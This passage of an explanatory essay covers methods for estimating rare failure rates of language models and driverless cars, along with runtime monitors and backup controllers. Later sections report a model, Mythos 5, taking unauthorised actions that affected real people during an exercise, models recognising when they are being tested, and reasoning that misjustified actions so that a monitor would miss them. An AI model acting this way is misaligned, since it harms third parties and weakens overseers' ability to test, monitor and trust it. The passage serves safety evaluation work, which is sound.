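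Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. But their reference values came from 10,000 plainly sampled answers per query. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, that many answers contain one failure on average, so the reference values are very rough.

They also mix the original model back in at every token, so the proposal can produce every answer the original can. Unlike a mixture over whole answers, this limits the weights too loosely to be useful. With an even mix at each token, a 100-token answer could still have a weight of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

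Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went down to $10^{-9}$, with much better reference values. They split the variance of the estimate $\hat\mu$ from $N$ answers, relative to the true probability $\mu$, into two parts:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of the copy's answers that are failures. The quantity $\chi^2$ is zero if the copy produces the various kinds of failure in the same proportions as the original model, and it grows as the proportions diverge. If 10% of the copy's answers are failures and $\chi^2$ is zero, 900 answers give a relative error of 10%, however small $\mu$ is.

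The 319 test events were mostly harmless, such as a particular word appearing in the continuation of "Once upon a time". Such events are easy to check because the model gives the word's probability at every step. Adding up the chances that the word first appears at each step gives an accurate reference value, even if the word never appears. The other events required three words together or a high score from a profanity detector. The table shows how many answers from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights, are needed to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time.

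| Event | Probability | Plain sampling | Altered copy | Saving in computation, including making the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word within 10 tokens | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| One word within 50 tokens | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three words in a given order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three words in any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
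| Three common words in a given order | $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | None (about 59 times more expensive) |

The last row shows that making a copy is wasted effort when failures are common enough to count directly. The savings were also generally smaller on Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion weights. Estimating its failure rate for single words within 10 tokens took 1,445 answers from the copy instead of 135 million plain ones.

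The method will be harder to apply to real dangers than to words. To make the copy, Yang and colleagues need a graded signal of how close the model is to the event. For an event such as an AI agent deleting important data, somebody would have to devise that signal. If it didn't cover some ways of deleting data, the copy might almost never use them, and the estimate would then usually be too low.

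As with the car that could leave its lane on either side, the observed weights might not show that the sampling missed some failures. Yang and colleagues say these weights can't certify coverage of unobserved failures, so they report estimates rather than upper bounds.

### Learning a distance to failure

Some failures of language models have an obvious score for subset simulation to use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study answers that waste computing power by going on far too long or repeating themselves. They score these answers by counting tokens or repeated phrases, so they need only the text. They tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on excessive length, with as few as 200 evaluations.

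The prompts are strings of tokens that a fixed procedure generates from random numbers. This makes the test distribution exact and repeatable, but no user writes such prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore call the resulting probabilities reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. They note that OpenAI's simulation of realistic conversations is closer to actual use but loses resolution when failures are rare.

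*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score for harmful content from examples. It passes each answer through a judge model and records the judge's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally. The score measures how far these lie in the direction of the activations of known failures. Successive thresholds on this score define the intermediate events.

A high score isn't the same as a failure, so the method adds a correction. Let $A$ be the event that the score exceeds some threshold, and $T$ a true failure. Bayes' theorem gives

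$$\mathbb{P}[T] = \mathbb{P}[A]\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}[T \mid A]}{\mathbb{P}[A \mid T]}.$$

For example, suppose 2% of answers exceed the threshold. If 60% of those answers are failures, and these make up 75% of all failures, the failure probability is $0.02 \times 0.6/0.75 = 1.6\%$.

Wang and colleagues first tried the approach, without this correction, on a classifier of handwritten digits, measuring how often small random changes to an image altered the classifier's answer. The average failure probability was about 0.4%. With the learned scores, average errors were 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional version of subset simulation, which overestimated the probability by a factor of 2.4.

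They then studied *jailbreaks*, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. An attacking model held 20-turn conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Llama-Guard-3-8B as the judge. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, which is within the reference values' uncertainty of about 28% either way. The estimates' true error could therefore be larger than 2.6%.

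The rarity in this test is also artificial. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues multiplied this rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand, and treated everyone else as harmless. If an attack works 10% of the time, about 900 ordinary trials are enough to estimate its success rate to within 10% of its value. Multiplying that estimate by one in a thousand then gives the overall failure rate.

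Anyone with enough labelled data to measure the correction directly can count the failures instead, because the formula above, applied to a random sample of labelled answers, returns the share of failures in that sample. Reusing an old correction is risky. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. Refitting it to labelled data from the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

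### Estimating from weights and activations

All the methods so far have to produce failures, or something close to them, to estimate how likely failures are. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether that probability could be estimated from a network's internals without an example of a failure.

The experiments used three small networks with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens of a particular kind, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. The networks always chose the most likely next token, so all the randomness was in the input. The task was to estimate how often a network would choose a particular token when the true probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the network $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) times, and the reference values came from $2^{32}$ (about 4.3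 billion) runs.

Their main method of this kind, *quadratic logit decomposition*, uses the activations just before the network outputs a token. It splits each recorded set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 recordings yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how often the network would output the target token.

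Engineers could do the same with braking tests. Suppose they record how slippery the road was and how late the pedestrian appeared in each of 300 emergency stops. Pairing every road with every pedestrian gives 90,000 combinations, some worse than anything in the records. This gives the right frequencies if slipperiness and the pedestrian's timing are independent. If people hurry across the road when it rains, it underestimates how often the worst combinations occur.

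Wu and Hilton compared this decomposition with two forms of importance sampling, which use the network's weights to search for inputs that produce the target token. Importance sampling did best, but the decomposition also beat plain sampling, in which the target token almost never appeared within the budget.

Searching can't find some rare failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody knows how to reverse the hash, so no feasible search finds an input that gives a chosen one, but treating the output as random immediately gives its approximate probability. An analysis of the internals might therefore account for some hidden triggers that tests can't find, though it would still assume that nothing in the network makes the output less random than it looks.

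Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same three networks in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

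Parulekar and Liu's method applies subset simulation to the activations, scoring them by how close the target token is to being the model's top output. Its estimates were less biased than the decomposition's but varied more from token to token. When the error measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly tied with it on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalised much more, the decomposition did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

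The new method also assumes that a distribution fitted to recorded activations describes unrecorded ones, and it samples from that distribution. Its estimates can be badly wrong if the real distribution has a different tail. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

Sampling may not be necessary for some networks. Parulekar and Liu report that Wu and others (2026) can beat sampling, even for rare events, by calculating how the mean, variance and similar quantities change from layer to layer. But Wu and others used untrained networks with random weights. The trained networks in these comparisons had at most four layers, and the failures were single tokens, which a simple filter could block.

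### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Wang and colleagues do prove a bound for their method. It relies on Ville's inequality, the result about the gambler that also underlies stochastic barrier certificates. If $\hat P$ is the estimate and $P$ the true probability, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\hat P \le \frac{P}{\delta}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad P \ge \delta\,\hat P.$$

This is a lower bound on the risk. If the estimate is $10^{-5}$, the true probability is at least $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence, but it could also be 10%. The paper's appendix wrongly describes the reported probability as "a statistically valid upper bound". The proof also assumes that the estimate for each level is not too high on average, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge isn't guaranteed for a finite number of samples.

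Importance sampling gives a similar lower bound with fewer assumptions. Its estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but a safety certificate requires an upper bound. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues and the estimates from activations provide neither bound.

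Counting failures among randomly chosen queries gives an upper bound on the failure rate, with a stated confidence, if the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the testers have to divide the bound by 0.8, and they need evidence for the 80% figure.

Testers can also get a valid upper bound from an altered copy of the model by using a defensive mixture, drawing half of the complete answers from the original model. But Dietrich and colleagues' bound cannot fall below $17/N$, where $N$ is the number of answers, so reaching $10^{-8}$ would take about 1.7 billion answers to the same query.

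## When operation differs from the tests

A language model that answers 300 million English queries without a failure may still fail often in Portuguese. Testing bounds the failure rate for the mix of situations in the tests, but real use often has a different mix.

### How a bound transfers

Let $P(s)$ be the frequency of situation $s$ in testing, $Q(s)$ its frequency in use, and $r(s)$ the probability that the system fails in it. Then

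$$p_{\text{test}} = \sum_s P(s)\,r(s), \qquad p_{\text{use}} = \sum_s Q(s)\,r(s).$$

If no situation is more than $M$ times as frequent in use as in testing, each term of the second sum is at most $M$ times the matching term of the first, so

$$p_{\text{use}} \le M\,p_{\text{test}}.$$

Suppose 5% of a braking system's test stops happen at night, compared with 20% of its stops in use, and nothing else differs. Then $M = 4$, and a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ in testing implies at most $4 \times 10^{-6}$ in use. To certify $10^{-6}$ for use, the testers need four times as many tests without a failure. Srivastava's triggers are rare in testing and common in use, so $M$ is enormous for them.

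If some situations occur in use but never in the tests, no finite $M$ works. A different bound uses the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of situations:

$$d = \tfrac12 \sum_s |Q(s) - P(s)|, \qquad p_{\text{use}} \le p_{\text{test}} + d.$$

The worst case is a system that fails in exactly the situations that have become more common. Suppose engineers test a car in a town that never freezes and find a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ per emergency stop. The company then sells it in a town where 1% of emergency stops happen on ice. The distance between test and operating conditions is only 0.01, but the failure probability could now be as high as about $10^{-2}$, ten thousand times the tested figure. If the car can never stop in time on ice, about 1% of emergency stops in the new town will fail.

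Engineers who know about the ice can do much better by testing on it separately. After 30,000 icy stops without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the car fails in at most one icy stop in 10,000. Since icy stops are 1% of the total, ice then adds at most $10^{-6}$ to the overall failure probability. The same approach works for any identified difference whose frequency is known.

Differences that nobody has identified are harder to deal with. Suppose one stop in a million involves something that never came up in testing. Engineers would need to record about 3 million stops in real use to have a 95% chance of capturing it at least once. Recording is easier than testing because any car with a camera can do it, whoever is driving. But somebody still has to notice that the recorded scene is new in a way that could affect the network's output.

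### New cities

Insurers must price this uncertainty whenever driverless taxis arrive somewhere new. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, modelled 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Each city's estimate is roughly a weighted average of its own record and the combined record of all four, with its own record given a weight of only 12% to 46%.

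A new city has no record of its own, so its estimate depends on how much crash rates vary between cities, and data from four cities provide little evidence about that. With a standard prior for this variation, Jang found that the predicted range for a new city covered several orders of magnitude. A tighter prior gave a more usable range, but the narrower range was not based on any additional driving data.

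Data from similar cities should give better predictions than data from dissimilar ones. Jang therefore trained a network to measure similarity from features such as street layout, population density and human crash records. Jang calculates that driverless taxis would have to operate in about twelve cities before the data could show whether this measure improves the predictions.

### Errors in the simulator

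A simulator can be wrong about how often situations occur, and also about what happens in them. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, its distribution for the next state is within a distance $d$ of the real one. Over a run of $K$ steps the errors add up to at most $Kd$, so

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + Kd.$$

A one-minute drive with ten steps per second has 600 steps. Even if $d$ is one in 10,000, the real failure probability could be six percentage points higher than the simulated one. Supporting a claim that the failure probability is about $10^{-6}$ per drive would require $d$ to be below two in a billion.

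This measure is also too strict, because it counts harmless errors. If the simulator always puts the car a millimetre from where the real car would go, $d$ can be as large as 1. Engineers can handle small errors as in the lane-keeping proof, by allowing a discrepancy of up to 10 centimetres per step. They then need to know only how often the discrepancy is larger. Without a physical limit on it, they need about 3 million real drives to show that at most one drive in a million contains a larger error.

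That many drives would be enough to test the car directly. But a record of how tyres and brakes behave stays useful when the software changes, as long as the new software drives the car through similar states.

A finding that a system is unsafe can hold despite much larger simulation errors than a finding that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in simulated traffic modelled on recorded human driving. They used importance sampling to estimate a rate of $3.01 \times 10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator would have to overestimate the crash rate about a thousandfold for this software to be as safe as a human driver. If the estimate had been half the human rate, one kind of hazard missing from the simulator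 could have reversed the verdict.

Such gaps are likely even with a lot of data. For a separate set of scripted tests, Liu and colleagues used 11,701 recorded examples to model how cars cut in. A manoeuvre that occurs in one in 10,000 cut-ins has a 31% chance of being absent from a record of that size. They also ran the software in a real car on a test track, but only to show that the method was feasible there, so the track runs don't establish how far the simulated crash rate is from the real one.

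### Software updates

The simulations also exposed a fault that made the software stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed it. Strictly speaking, results from before the fix do not count towards the repaired version's safety record.

Jang treats each release of driving software as a sudden change in risk, whereas a population of human drivers changes gradually. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 17 million a month. If it released a new version every month and counted each version's miles separately, a month without a fatal crash would give a 95% upper bound of about 18 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, eight times the human rate in the cities where Waymo operates.

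Engineers can carry the old record over if they can limit how much has changed. Let $c$ be the probability that, at some point in a drive, the new version would choose a different action from the old one. Until that point the two drives are identical, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + c.$$

Engineers can measure $c$ without new driving by feeding the new version recordings of the old version's drives. About 3 million drives with no difference between the versions would show that $c$ is at most $10^{-6}$.

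This works well for a small repair to an ordinary program. If the repair affects only roundabouts, $c$ is at most the share of drives that include one, and the engineers can concentrate new tests on those drives. Retraining a network usually changes almost every output slightly, which makes $c$ close to 1 and the bound useless. The engineers then need evidence that most of the changes are too small to matter.

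### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have given the same result.

Language models can recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Part of the evidence comes from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model's reasoning described a real software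 developer as a simulated part of the exercise.

In October, AISI published an analysis of what had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It reports tests of eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of unauthorised action in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

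The newer Anthropic models also raised the possibility much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The improvement might therefore come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit it to training.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system recognises a share $a$ of its tests and never fails in those. Suppose also that the remaining tests resemble real use, where the system never thinks it is in a test. Then

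$$p_{\text{use}} = \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-a}.$$

If a system behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, it fails ten times as often in use as in testing, and 1,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 100 tests it doesn't recognise. If it recognises every test, the results place no limit on its behaviour in use. In terms of the first transfer bound, situations that don't look like tests are $1/(1-a)$ times as frequent in use as in testing, where $a$ is the fraction of tests the system recognises.

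Testers could discard the tests a model recognises if they could identify them, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the idea that it was being tested unprompted only 2% of the time, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true share of recognised tests could lie anywhere between the two figures, or even outside them.

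The newer models' good results on this test are weaker evidence that they would behave well in real use than the failure counts suggest, though none of this shows that they would misbehave.

Bad test results are also open to doubt, because a model might do something in a simulation that it would not do to real people. In 89% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results from its software tools were fabricated. But during the July incident, Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when a model states that nothing is real.

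Their experiments also show a simpler gap between testing and use. Six of seven models frequently took an unauthorised action in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. A test that only asked questions would have missed this problem even if no model had recognised it as a test.

### Watching a certificate while the system runs

One way around these problems is to keep checking the system in service, where the situations are real. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for barrier certificates trained on data in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. The certificate's function $B$ should not rise on average from one step to the next, but this condition may fail if the training data were too sparse or the world has changed.

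Their monitor bets against the certificate. It starts with an evidence score of $W_0 = 1$ and updates it after every step:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\left(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\right).$$

The stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on what has already happened. It is larger when $B$ has risen steadily in recent steps and zero when $B$ has mostly been falling. It never exceeds $1/B(x_t)$, which keeps the score from going below zero.

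If the certificate is valid, these bets don't increase the score on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 20. This limit on false alarms is *anytime-valid*, meaning it holds even if the monitor checks the score after every step and can stop at any time. An ordinary 5% test repeated at every step would eventually raise far more false alarms.

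The limit applies to a single run, so a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could average up to 50 false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, each trip would need a threshold of 20,000.

Evidence takes time to build up. If the score grows by 2% per step, it takes about 150 steps to reach 20 and about 500 to reach 20,000. In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, a neural barrier certificate was invalid from the start, yet the score took about 300 of a run's 400 steps to reach the alarm level. Without intervention, 43% of runs left the safe set. Stopping each run at its alarm, using a setting that required extra evidence early in the run, reduced this to 23%.

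An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean danger. In another experiment, added noise made a valid certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although no run left the safe set. A system may also drift towards danger without contradicting its certificate, in which case the monitor raises no alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens, because it covers only false alarms.

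The most realistic test used a simulated robot arm that followed written instructions, such as to put a bowl on a plate. Cao and colleagues introduced faults that turned the arm's movements in the wrong direction or pushed its hand sideways. The robot stopped and locked its joints when an alarm went off.

| Setting | Faulty runs that left the workspace, out of 180 | Limit on false alarms per run |
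|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | — |
| Stop at the standard threshold | 40 | 10% |
| Stop at a lower early threshold | 19 | 27% |

The lower threshold saves more runs but has a looser guarantee. In practice, there were no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. In some of the 19 remaining failures, the arm left its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, which was too fast for any evidence to build up. The monitor read the exact positions of the joints and objects from the simulator, whereas a real robot would have to estimate some of them from its sensors.

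The stopped robots rarely finished their tasks. Cao and colleagues then used recorded faulty runs to correct the robot's commands. In 180 runs with these corrections, the robot left the workspace once and completed the task 101 times, up from 12. Because the corrected robot is a new version, these runs are the only evidence about it, and they give a 95% upper bound of about 2.6% on its failure rate.

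### Handing over to a simple backup

A monitor can act before evidence of a fault accumulates if it can work out what the system could do next. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, is based on this idea. A complex, uncertified controller runs the system most of the time. A monitor checks each action and hands control to a simple, verified backup before the system reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

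Let $R$ be an invariant set for the backup, lying inside the safe set. The monitor allows an action $a$ in state $x$ only if

$$f(x, a, w) \in R \quad \text{for every allowed disturbance } w.$$

If the action fails this check, the backup acts instead, and the next state is in $R$ because the backup always keeps the system there. A system that starts in $R$ therefore stays in $R$, whatever the uncertified controller does.

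For the lane-keeping car, let an untested neural network choose the steering $u$. The next offset is $x + u + w$, where $w$ is a gust of at most 0.1 metres in either direction. The backup is the old controller, $u = -0.2x$, and $R$ is the whole lane, $|x| \le 1$. The monitor allows the network's command if $|x + u| \le 0.9$ and otherwise uses the backup, which gives $|x + u| = 0.8|x| \le 0.8$. Either way, the gust can't push the car out of its lane.

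This proof covers the car with the division bug, a bug that thousands of random samples could easily have missed. When the faulty software commands a swerve of a metre and a half, the monitor blocks it. The proof uses no property of the network, so it requires no tests of the network and holds whether or not the network can recognise a test. It also remains valid after any software update that doesn't change the monitor or the backup.

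The proof requires a bound on the dynamics. If gusts can reach 0.3 metres, even the backup can fail to keep the car safe. Simplex's critical assumption is therefore about the physics of the car rather than the network. Engineers have better grounds for that assumption, but a record of past gusts still can't confirm it. As Cao and colleagues point out, related methods known as *shielding* also assume a model of the system. Their own monitor doesn't need one, which is partly why it can be too late.

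The backup also needs enough time. At 45 mph on a wet road, a car needs about 50 metres to stop, and a half-second handover adds 10 more. A monitor designed for wet roads must brake for anybody standing in the road 60 metres ahead, even on a dry day when 35 metres would be enough. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, no backup can stop the car in time. A monitor that allowed for this possibility everywhere would make the car drive very slowly on any busy street. The monitor can also only respond to a pedestrian its sensors detect, so unless another sensor is reliable enough, it is still necessary to prove things about camera images, which is difficult.

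The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the uncertified controller. Pilots can black out in a hard turn or lose track of where the ground is. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System constantly predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the recovery and then gives control back to the pilot. In 2016 it pulled an F-16 out of a dive over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness.

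The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots. That is strong evidence that the design works in real emergencies, but estimating its failure probability would also require knowing in how many dives it acted too late or not at all. The system has advantages that a city car lacks, because engineers know how sharply an F-16 can climb and mountains don't appear suddenly, as a pedestrian can from behind a van. It waits until almost the last moment to act because pilots who fly low on purpose would not tolerate constant interruptions.

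### Cheaper proofs for the monitor

A monitor and its backup can be short, ordinary programs, and AI has made it much cheaper to prove properties of ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that formal verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

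These were proofs of security properties, whereas a proof for a monitor would have to show that the monitor hands over control whenever its rule requires. Such a proof can't show that the rule is right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and argue that choosing these well is now the bottleneck. For the lane-keeping monitor, a proof could establish that the program blocks every command with $|x + u| > 0.9$, but not that gusts stay below 0.1 metres.

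### Backups for language models

An obvious backup for a chatbot is a program that replaces the answer with a refusal. Such a program is simple, and engineers could verify it completely. Deciding when to use it is harder. The lane-keeping monitor adds two numbers and compares the result with 0.9, but no formula can calculate whether an answer about chemistry will get somebody hurt, because that depends on who reads it and what else they know.

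Developers therefore often use a second AI model as the monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical for AI agents, with the second model reviewing the agent's actions and its written reasoning. This can prevent many failures, but it replaces the simple verified monitor of the Simplex design with another large network whose failure probability is unknown.

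If the monitor misses a share $m$ of failures, the combined failure probability is $m$ times the original one. To show with 95% confidence that $m$ is at most 1%, the monitor must catch every one of about 300 representative failures. If the model fails once in 100 million queries, collecting 300 failures takes about 30 billion queries, and evaluators need a way to find them without the monitor. Deliberately provoked failures are easier to collect, but the monitor may be better or worse at catching those.

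The two models can also share a weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which Mythos 5's reasoning wrongly justified its actions, so the company's monitor would probably not have flagged them. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its actions is least useful when that account is wrong.

Stopping isn't always safe for agents either. A car stopped at the side of the road is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them unusable. Some actions also leave no time for recovery. An email can be read within seconds of being sent, so a monitor has to check it before the agent sends it, which again requires judging its content.

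A proper backup is possible where engineers can limit what the agent can affect. If an agent can only edit files inside an isolated computer, a verified program can save a copy of the files before each session and restore it afterwards. This protects the files from any mistake the agent makes, as long as the isolation holds and nobody acts on the altered files before they are restored.
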